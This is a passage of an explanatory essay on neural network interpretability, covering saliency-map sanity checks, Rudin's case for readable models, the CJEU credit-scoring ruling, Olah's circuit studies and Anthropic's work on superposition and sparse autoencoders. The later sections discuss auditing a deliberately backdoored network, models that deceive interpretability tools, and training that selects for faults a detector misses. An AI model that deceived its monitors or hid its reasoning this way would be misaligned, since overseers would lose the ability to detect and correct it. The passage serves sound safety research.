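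Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network's units. Its maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided GradCAM, which combines those maps with a coarser one from GradCAM, failed in the same way. Plain gradients and GradCAM itself both passed.

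Two other methods were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient produced maps in which the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but whether a pixel counted for or against the label changed almost at once. The multiplication explains much of why the bird stayed visible. A black background pixel has the value 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the shape of a white digit on black appears in the map whichever network is used.

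Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The outline of a bird in a saliency map is therefore not evidence that the network based its decision on the bird, though a person who sees it will naturally think so.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed. It describes tests on images containing more than one object, only one of which determines the label. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The result of a sanity check therefore depends on the task, and calling the method useless would be too strong. The paper also notes that the correct map is generally unknown. This is a problem for every method, including the ones that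 passed, because a map that changes with the network may still misrepresent it.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought it was a mistake to rely on explanations of opaque models for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Any explanation they need in addition to the model therefore differs from it somewhere, and the reader doesn't know where.

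She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts who will be arrested again from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data she had worked with. Someone could imitate the model fairly well with a rule that uses race, and then tell a black defendant that the model predicted another arrest because of his race, even though the model never used it.

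The first argument works best against explanations that are substitute models, such as TREPAN's trees. A true statement about one case doesn't have to replace the model. For the two-input network at (1, 1), "switching off either input would change the answer" is exactly right, but it isn't enough to reproduce the network. Rudin would presumably reply that such statements leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Both show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

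Her alternative is to use models that people can read in the first place. The example she is best known for is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
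- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list reads like a few of MYCIN's rules, but an algorithm called CORELS, not an expert, produced it using data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, for example, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included. The algorithm also proves that no other list of the permitted kind does better by this measure.

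Rudin compares CORELS with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that across ten splits of the data, the two-year predictions of rule lists from CORELS were right 66.5% of the time on average and those of COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is well within the variation between splits, so it is fair to conclude that they are equally accurate.

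The short list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If people filling in the COMPAS form get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Neither COMPAS nor the rule list considers how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this about COMPAS, but anyone who reads the rule list can see it. A readable model can still be unfair, however. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people.

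The comparison is also less relevant to neural networks than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin says that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it, so it is secret but probably not opaque. The fact that three rules can match a secret questionnaire reflects badly on the company that sells it, but is little evidence of whether simple rules could replace AlexNet.

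Rudin argues more broadly that people assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability without checking. She criticises a chart in DARPA's call for proposals that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because it wasn't based on data. (Gunning and Aha do call the chart "notional".) The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model won a prize anyway, and Rudin reports that the black boxes were no more accurate. She suggests that many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple.

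This is persuasive for tables of data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel in an image has no such meaning, so a rule about whether the 4,017th pixel is dark would be easy to read but useless. Rudin concedes that a short list of pixels makes no sense as a model. Language has a similar problem, since the meaning of a word depends so much on the words around it. Nobody has a list of rules short enough to read that can translate a page or answer questions about it.

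For images, Rudin offers a neural network with a readable last step. During training, it picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new photograph by adding up how closely its parts resemble the prototypes. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The network actually classifies by this comparison, so the fidelity problem does not arise for that step. But the trained layers underneath still produce the resemblance scores, so a user can see that two throats scored as similar without knowing which features led to that score. Researchers have since built networks meant to be readable throughout.

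Rudin also proposed that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performed equally well. She noted that European law required only an explanation and did not make clear whether it had to be accurate or complete.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave part of an answer on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was actually good.

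The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna appointed an expert, according to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. He also wanted her to see a year of other scores from the same formula, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

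The CJEU set a different standard. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, interprets the judgment to mean that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation.

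The words "actually applied" partly answer Rudin's complaint, since they rule out a plausible story that the system never followed. They may also rule out LIME's explanations, because its simple model only approximates the one that made the decision. Telling someone what a change in her data would have done avoids this difficulty. The company can make the change, run the real system again and report the result, which is exactly right for that change. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person.

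Explanations of single decisions reveal little of the whole mechanism. Suppose the two-input network decided on phone contracts and refused a customer whose data were (1, 1). She could truthfully be told that she would have got the contract if her first value had been 0. This would be useful to her, because she could dispute that value or argue that it ought not to matter. But she might easily conclude that low values are good, when the network also refuses customers with (0, 0). She doesn't need to know that to challenge her own refusal, but someone who wanted to establish that the network never refuses a certain kind of customer would. Explanations like hers wouldn't settle that question unless they covered every case.

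Such an investigator would want the algorithm, which the CJEU considered an inadequate explanation for a customer. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can do this without working out how the system would treat anyone else. Austrian law had generally denied customers access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

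## Reverse engineering image networks neuron by neuron

Chris Olah, who studied neural networks at Google and then led the Clarity team at OpenAI, wanted to know how a network works in every case, whereas a customer can contest a refusal without knowing how the system treats anyone else. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) asks whether people can reverse engineer a trained network and remarks that most interpretability research doesn't try to. He challenged other researchers to fully understand a single network. Nobody understood any non-trivial one, and he thought one success would change the debate, even if it took immense effort.

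MIRI had wanted people to understand a design before running it, and researchers who explained trained networks had mostly accepted approximations. Olah wanted a complete and exact account of a network that already existed. People now call this mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they interact.

He had tried other methods first. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview, he describes a couple that failed, including one based on topology. He ended up with an "almost stupidly simple approach", which was to work out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect. (A neuron is one of the simple units described in the first section.)

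### Making an image that excites a neuron

Researchers often look at the weights in a network's first layer, because those weights multiply the red, green and blue values of the image. They rarely look at weights deeper in the network, where each weight connects two neurons whose meaning nobody knows. Olah compares neurons to the variables in a program and weights to its code. Nobody can follow the code without knowing what the variables stand for, so researchers have to understand the neurons before they can understand the weights.

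His main tool was feature visualization, which he and his colleagues described in a 2017 tutorial and which builds on research going back to at least 2009. It produces an image that makes one neuron's output as large as possible:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and record the neuron's output.
3. Calculate how much that output would change if each pixel changed slightly.
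4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the output.
5. Repeat until the output stops rising.

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. This procedure keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Generating an image to activate a neuron shows which features cause it to respond, while photographs also contain features that merely appear alongside the cause. Photographs of dogs strongly activate one of the neurons Olah studied, but that neuron might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur that grows on heads. The image generated for this neuron combines a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. All of this is in the image because it raised the neuron's output.

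The two-input network from the first section shows that the procedure can miss a difference between units. Its hidden units are h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose the inputs must stay between 0 and 1 and the search starts at (0.6, 0.7). Raising either input raises both units, so the search ends at (1, 1) for both. The two "images" are identical, although h1 responds when only one input is on and h2 does not. Finding this difference requires running the ordinary inputs as well.

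Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem in the comments on a 2019 post about Olah's views. A wide enough search produces bizarre images that don't look like anything, which suggested to him that people don't really understand what the neurons represent. Researchers usually restrict the search to more natural-looking images, so the result partly reflects their restrictions. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) treats these images mainly as memorable names for neurons, backed by some evidence, and says that anyone who wants to be confident has to investigate much further.

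### Three claims about networks

Most of this work was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons that learned from ImageNet, the same collection of photographs as AlexNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, summed up what they thought they had found in three claims:

1. Networks consist of features, which people can rigorously study and understand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and often simply to one neuron.
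2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call this universality.

They label the claims speculative and compare them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

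One of their circuits in InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, which run over several layers and suppress each other. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues note that this makes the circuit behave a bit like the exactly-one rule. They were surprised that training had produced it, since the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of direction.

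A claim to understand a circuit can be tested by changing the circuit and checking whether the network behaves as predicted. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other networks. They had also found detectors nobody had predicted, for boundaries between finely textured and smooth areas. If universality is true, work on one network makes the next one easier, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks and, as *Zoom In* puts it, "hope they stop changing every year."

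### Ten neurons that detect curves

Many researchers doubted that neurons in the middle of a network meant anything. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) try to resolve this question by studying a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves in a particular orientation, even though the network was trained only to label photographs.

Feature visualization produced curves for these neurons every time, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. But a neuron might respond to something different when it is only weakly active. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the neurons. He labeled each patch as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way, or unrelated. The patches that activated the neuron most were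 reliably curves facing the right way, and those that suppressed it most were curves facing the wrong way.

The weak activations were less clear. The neuron is active for about 11% of patches, usually only slightly, and most of those patches contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues argue that counting patches is misleading, because a strong activation affects the rest of the network more than a weak one. If a neuron outputs 10 for each of ninety patches and 300 for each of three others, both groups contribute 900 to its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the curve neuron's output.

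Cammarata and his colleagues attribute the remaining activations to noise and labelling mistakes. When they traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused the activations, they found faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled unrelated. He had also started to see afterimages after staring at so many curves. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own earlier neurons as evidence against the human labels that were meant to check the network.

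Photographs can also mislead by coincidence. Many of the images that most excited this neuron showed clocks, so someone could have mistaken it for a clock detector. To rule out such coincidences, the researchers drew artificial curves and varied their orientation, radius and colour. Simple drawings raised the neurons' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour made little difference. Sharp angles excited the neurons less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded the angles into curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually became inactive and the next one in the family became active.

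The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. So "detects curves" describes these neurons well in general but does not predict their output for every image.

### Writing the weights by hand

Besides running these tests, which all probe the neuron from outside, the researchers studied how the network builds it. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid connecting a simple curve detector to a better one in a later layer is five by five. When both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when there are pieces of curve at the right places along an arc. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the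 arc are negative. The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the detector.

If this account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. The team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying the trained numbers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the handwritten detectors with the natural ones on artificial curves and found that they behaved similarly over a range of radii and orientations. The researchers could also put the handwritten part into the trained network in place of the original. According to Neel Nanda, a researcher who surveyed this work in *200 COP in MI*, the network then mostly recovered its original performance. (Nanda warns that image networks are not his speciality.)

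This is a much harder test than LIME or TREPAN faces, because the researchers wrote the weights by hand to imitate the mechanism they had read from the trained weights, not just the network's answers. Rudin had argued that an explanation that perfectly matched a model could replace it, and the Clarity team replaced part of a model with their explanation of that part.

But the match was not perfect. *Zoom In* acknowledges that the curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose role its authors don't understand. They think any other kind of image that activates these neurons must be rare or activate them only weakly. That is enough to establish that curve detectors exist, but it would not be enough to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

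The circuit was also a small part of the network. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The largest circuit the team had carefully understood by 2021 contained about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it. Even at a week for every ten neurons, one person would need about 19 years to study all of InceptionV1. They say they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance and spent the months on details. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a rough map of the network, but vouching for all of it would require the details too.

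### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons did not have one meaning, which was a bigger obstacle than the amount of labour. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that all three share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

Neurons with several meanings make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can change one without changing the others.

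InceptionV1 sometimes represents a feature with a single neuron in one layer, then spreads it over several neurons in the next. For example, one neuron detects cars by the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. It does little harm to the network's accuracy as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

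Even the curve family was incomplete. The ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations, which the team partly explained by other neurons that respond to curves in two directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a later tool for separating mixed features, to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps but can't be seen by studying one neuron at a time. So researchers can understand every neuron they have identified as a curve detector and still miss some of the network's curve features.

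### A second chance before release

Olah hoped that this research would make advanced AI safer. The fullest early account of how it would do so is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah replied that it was "pretty accurate" and gave much of the credit to his colleagues. The post lists four uses of interpretability, starting with the one that Olah considered most important.

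Olah called this a mulligan, a golf term for a second try after a bad shot. Developers would examine what an AI had learned before releasing it. If it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and train another. Ideally, they would keep checking as they built more capable systems instead of waiting until the last moment.

For this to work, the tools have to find problems reliably. Olah's team measured their progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Because the first researcher chose the modification, the auditor's answer can be checked against a known right answer, which most earlier tests of explanations lacked. Filan later wrote that he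 would like to know how often the auditors had won. Other researchers have since played versions of the game with language models.

Hubinger adds the condition that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. A network that mislabels pets meets this condition because it has no goals that the audit could affect.

Yudkowsky objected in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that finding a fault doesn't fix it. If developers discover that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people, they still don't know how to build a more capable one that isn't. If they refuse to run the system, another company may build a similar one a couple of years later.

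Whether it is safe to train another model after one fails an audit depends on the training method. Suppose a hypothetical audit catches 90% of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one, and developers keep training new models until one passes. If half of the models they train are dangerous, about 9% of those that pass will be dangerous. If 99% are dangerous, that figure rises to about 91%. The audit is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, most of the models it passes are dangerous ones that it cannot detect.

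So Yudkowsky is right that auditing cannot replace a training method that often works, but it can still be very useful to developers who have one. A fault that people can point to inside a network might also persuade other companies to stop, as Christiano had hoped good evidence of danger would.

### Better designs, better reasons and microscopes

Olah's second hope was that understanding networks would change how people design them. Researchers mostly improved networks by trying many things and keeping whatever scored best. With better tools, they could find out why a network works and design the next one deliberately. In an analogy of Olah's that Hubinger passes on, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge properly, they would notice if nobody had analysed the next one.

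This would partly meet the older demand for transparent design, since builders would again use parts they understood. They would have learned how those parts worked by taking apart networks that nobody had designed.

Better understanding could also help people build more powerful AI sooner. Olah accepted this risk but thought the benefits outweighed it. If deliberate design proved better than trial and error, AI would advance faster, but its builders would also understand it better. If it didn't, the research would do little to speed up AI and would still be useful for audits. Raymond Arnold, commenting as Raemon, suggested that people might instead learn enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe. Olah answered that deliberate design was still far behind trial and error, so he expected interpretability to improve safety before it sped up AI much. That was a reasonable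 reply in 2019, but relying on it requires someone to notice when deliberate design catches up.

The third use was to give a network feedback on how it reaches an answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. For example, the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow could be penalised during training whenever an interpretability tool showed that it was using the background. Training would then favour networks that reach correct answers for good reasons.

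It would equally favour networks that use the snow in some way the tool doesn't detect, since both kinds avoid the penalty. Olah and his co-authors had themselves warned in an earlier article that the model might end up fooling them this way. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argues more generally that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some models with fewer bad thoughts and some whose bad thoughts are harder to detect. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final audit. But if they keep retraining whenever a model fails that audit, they gradually select for models whose faults it misses too.

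The fourth use was "microscope AI", a term coined by Nick Cammarata. People would train a network to make predictions and then study what it had learned. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give its users the knowledge of language implicit in its weights instead of translations. People would then decide what to do with that knowledge, so the network would never have to act in the world.

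Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with AI systems that act, and was mostly betting on the other three uses. Filan suggested Go as a test. By the time he wrote, people could study Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, and professionals had changed how they played the corners as a result. But they had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

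Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a similar complaint about the whole field in a 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that for most of what people wanted interpretability to do, another method would probably work better. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bank example fits his argument well, since ten test applications exposed the discrimination.

Olah's answer, in effect, is that people can only test for problems they have thought of. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images to captions. His team found that about 5% of its last layer had to do with geography, which he said he would never have guessed. They also found neurons related to almost every characteristic that American discrimination law protects, including pregnancy and disability, while most people who tested such systems for bias were checking for race and gender.

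These neurons do not prove that CLIP discriminates against pregnant women. Finding out would require the kind of test Segerie prefers, but researchers might not have thought to run it without looking inside the model. Interpretability seems most useful here as a way to find possible problems to test for, which is much less than Olah's team was aiming for.

### Turning a network back into code

Olah's larger ambition depends on an analogy with ordinary software. A programmer writes source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a long string of numbers for the machine. Someone who has lost the source code can try to reconstruct it from those numbers. Training also produces a string of numbers, and Olah wanted to produce source code for them even though none had ever existed.

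He thought the result might be gigantic, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People could still understand it piece by piece, as programmers do with Linux. But it would fail Lipton's strict test of transparency, and Muehlhauser's doubt about 100,000 rules also applies.

Wei Dai asked in the comments on Hubinger's post what it would mean for such code to be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that the code should be able to replace the network without affecting final accuracy, and that the team was not interested in readable approximations.

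Goh's standard is demanding, but it requires only equal accuracy, and two equally accurate networks can get different photographs wrong. For safety, the code would have to match the network's answers, including its mistakes, on the inputs that matter, which may be very rare.

People also disagreed about whether any of this would remain possible as AI improved. Hubinger reproduces a graph Olah liked to draw, which plots how easily people can interpret a model against how capable it is. In the graph, very simple models are easy to interpret, because anyone can read a formula with a few terms. Somewhat larger networks are harder, because they can't represent the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. Networks then become easier to interpret again as they get good enough to form clear concepts. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. He guessed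 that this trend would continue until about human level, and that networks would then become permanently harder to interpret as they developed concepts that were still clear but alien to people.

The graph was a conjecture, and a comparison between two image networks is little evidence for it. If the graph is right, interpretability will become less useful just as AI becomes more capable than people, which is when Yudkowsky and others most wanted guarantees. Hubinger thought the final drop might not happen if AI systems helped people interpret them. Olah supposed, in what he called wild speculation, that a version of AlphaGo had concepts no Go player has, and he hoped that people could learn them with enough effort.

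Filan objected that even if a network's concepts are familiar, people may not be able to find them in its numbers. People understand the concepts in a human brain, but neuroscientists cannot read most of them from its wiring. He also did not expect inspecting weights and neurons by hand to scale to much larger networks.

Olah answered that circuits often repeat, so someone who understands a curve detector in one orientation largely understands the rest of the family. He added that society might pay a great many people to do the work if the stakes were high enough. If full understanding proved impossible, he suggested, people might still understand one critical part of a network, such as whatever it uses to manipulate others. Failing that, they might catch some problems, even if they couldn't promise to catch them all, or learn how common such problems were becoming.

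Later networks support both Olah and Filan. CLIP is more capable than InceptionV1, and its concepts are more like those people use. One of its neurons responds to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. But in his 2023 talk, Olah said that language models had much more superposition than image networks, which made their individual neurons harder to read even if the concepts were clear. He thought that how useful mechanistic interpretability would be for safety depended on whether researchers could solve that problem.

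## Counting every feature in a language model

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah left OpenAI to start the AI company Anthropic, where they turned from image networks to language models. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a few neurons had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Olah's earlier team had needed months to study ten neurons, even though each had the clear role of detecting curves.

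The Anthropic researchers wanted to separate the features anyway, largely for safety. If people could list and check every feature in a model, they might be able to show that the model would never do certain things. This is a very demanding standard for a network that already exists.

### Three features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about cats, tax or chess. Each feature can have its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

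- cats: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text by adding up the directions of the features present in it. It checks for a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and changing a negative total to 0.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for cats | Reading for tax | Reading for chess |
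|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cats and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none is. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If the features occur independently and each is present in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in about 0.03% of texts, but this rises to half of texts if each feature is present in half of them.

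Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn this scheme through training alone. They trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

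Larger layers have far more room. A layer with n numbers has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Language also has plenty of rare features to fill them. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public profile, including several of the paper's co-authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

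Neither stored number corresponds to a single feature. The first is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both tax and chess, while the second is positive for tax and negative for chess. Someone who studied the numbers one at a time, as researchers had studied neurons, would find both confusing and might never notice the three simple features they encode.

### A claim about everything in the model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Tests cannot provide this confidence because nobody can try every input. But a model has a limited number of features, so people could in principle check every feature instead. The paper compares this to a universal quantifier, the logician's term for "for every". It calls this hope "enumerative safety" and credits Nelson Elhage with recognising its potential importance and Amodei with developing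 it further.

The full argument would go something like this:

1. Everything the model does results from its features and the circuits that connect them.
2. People list all the features.
3. They pick out every feature that has to do with deception.
4. They trace the circuits that use those features and find that none of them leads the model to deceive anyone.

The model would then be safe in this respect even on inputs nobody had tried. The list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for, just as Olah's team had found CLIP's neurons for pregnancy and disability by chance.

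The fourth step is necessary because a model probably has some deception features. Elhage and colleagues expect a model that represents the world to represent its unsavoury parts too. A model could hardly follow a detective story, for example, without some representation of lying. They therefore suggest a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Supporting that claim requires examining the circuits as well as listing the features.

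The first two steps also assume that people know what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to call something a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a neuron just for it. They admit this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to an existing model, because identifying the model's features would require a much larger one.

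### An attempt to avoid the problem in training

Researchers could avoid having to untangle features by training models without superposition. This would partly revive transparent design, since people could list a model's features by listing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought such models were possible but expected them to perform much worse.

Bricken and colleagues tried it and decided that the problem was more fundamental. They explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. Training reduces a measure of prediction error called the loss.

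If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though this model has no superposition.

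When the researchers forced real models to use very few neurons at a time, superposition disappeared but many neurons still had several meanings. They concluded that changing the design would not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning, at least with the usual training to predict text. They went back to interpreting models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

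Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers use it like this:

1. Run the model on a huge amount of text and record the activity of one layer at each token. Call this list of numbers x.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f1(x), f2(x) and so on. None of them can be negative, and most should be 0.
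3. Train a decoder that rebuilds x from those strengths.
4. Look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a name. Another language model can help with this.

The decoder uses the formula

x ≈ b + Σ fi(x)·di

where di is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all of these to make the following as small as possible, on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fi(x)

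Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

The penalty matters because there are many ways to rebuild the same activity. In the example with three features, the stored numbers (1, 0) could mean "cats" at strength 1, or "cats" at strength 2 plus "tax" and "chess" at strength 1 each, since the last two partly cancel the first. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty leads the autoencoder to the first description, which is simpler and correct.

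But a penalty on strength can also favour a wrong description. For a text about cats and tax, the correct description has a total strength of 2. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, halfway between the cats and tax directions, it can rebuild the same numbers with a single feature at strength 1. If cats and tax often come up together, training may add a "cats and tax" feature that the model itself doesn't use. So the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder's size and settings.

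An autoencoder with too little room instead misses features entirely. Suppose it learns only "cats" and "tax". When a text about chess arrives, adding any amount of either feature makes the reconstruction worse, so the autoencoder activates neither. The whole chess feature ends up in the reconstruction error, where it looks like noise.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. To measure how much these features captured, they replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21% of the increase caused by removing the layer's activity altogether, so they say the features recover 79% of the layer's contribution. An autoencoder with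 131,072 features and its own penalty setting recovered 94.5%.

They call completeness "the question we're least able to answer" and advise readers to treat these percentages with considerable caution. They expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further improvement requires more features than the last. A feature that matters for one token in ten million hardly changes the average loss, so an autoencoder could in principle recover 94.5% of the layer's contribution and still miss most of the layer's features.

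There was also no fixed number of features to find. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder, with 4,096 features, had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction they had not been looking for. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that ever larger autoencoders would approach an ideal set of features.

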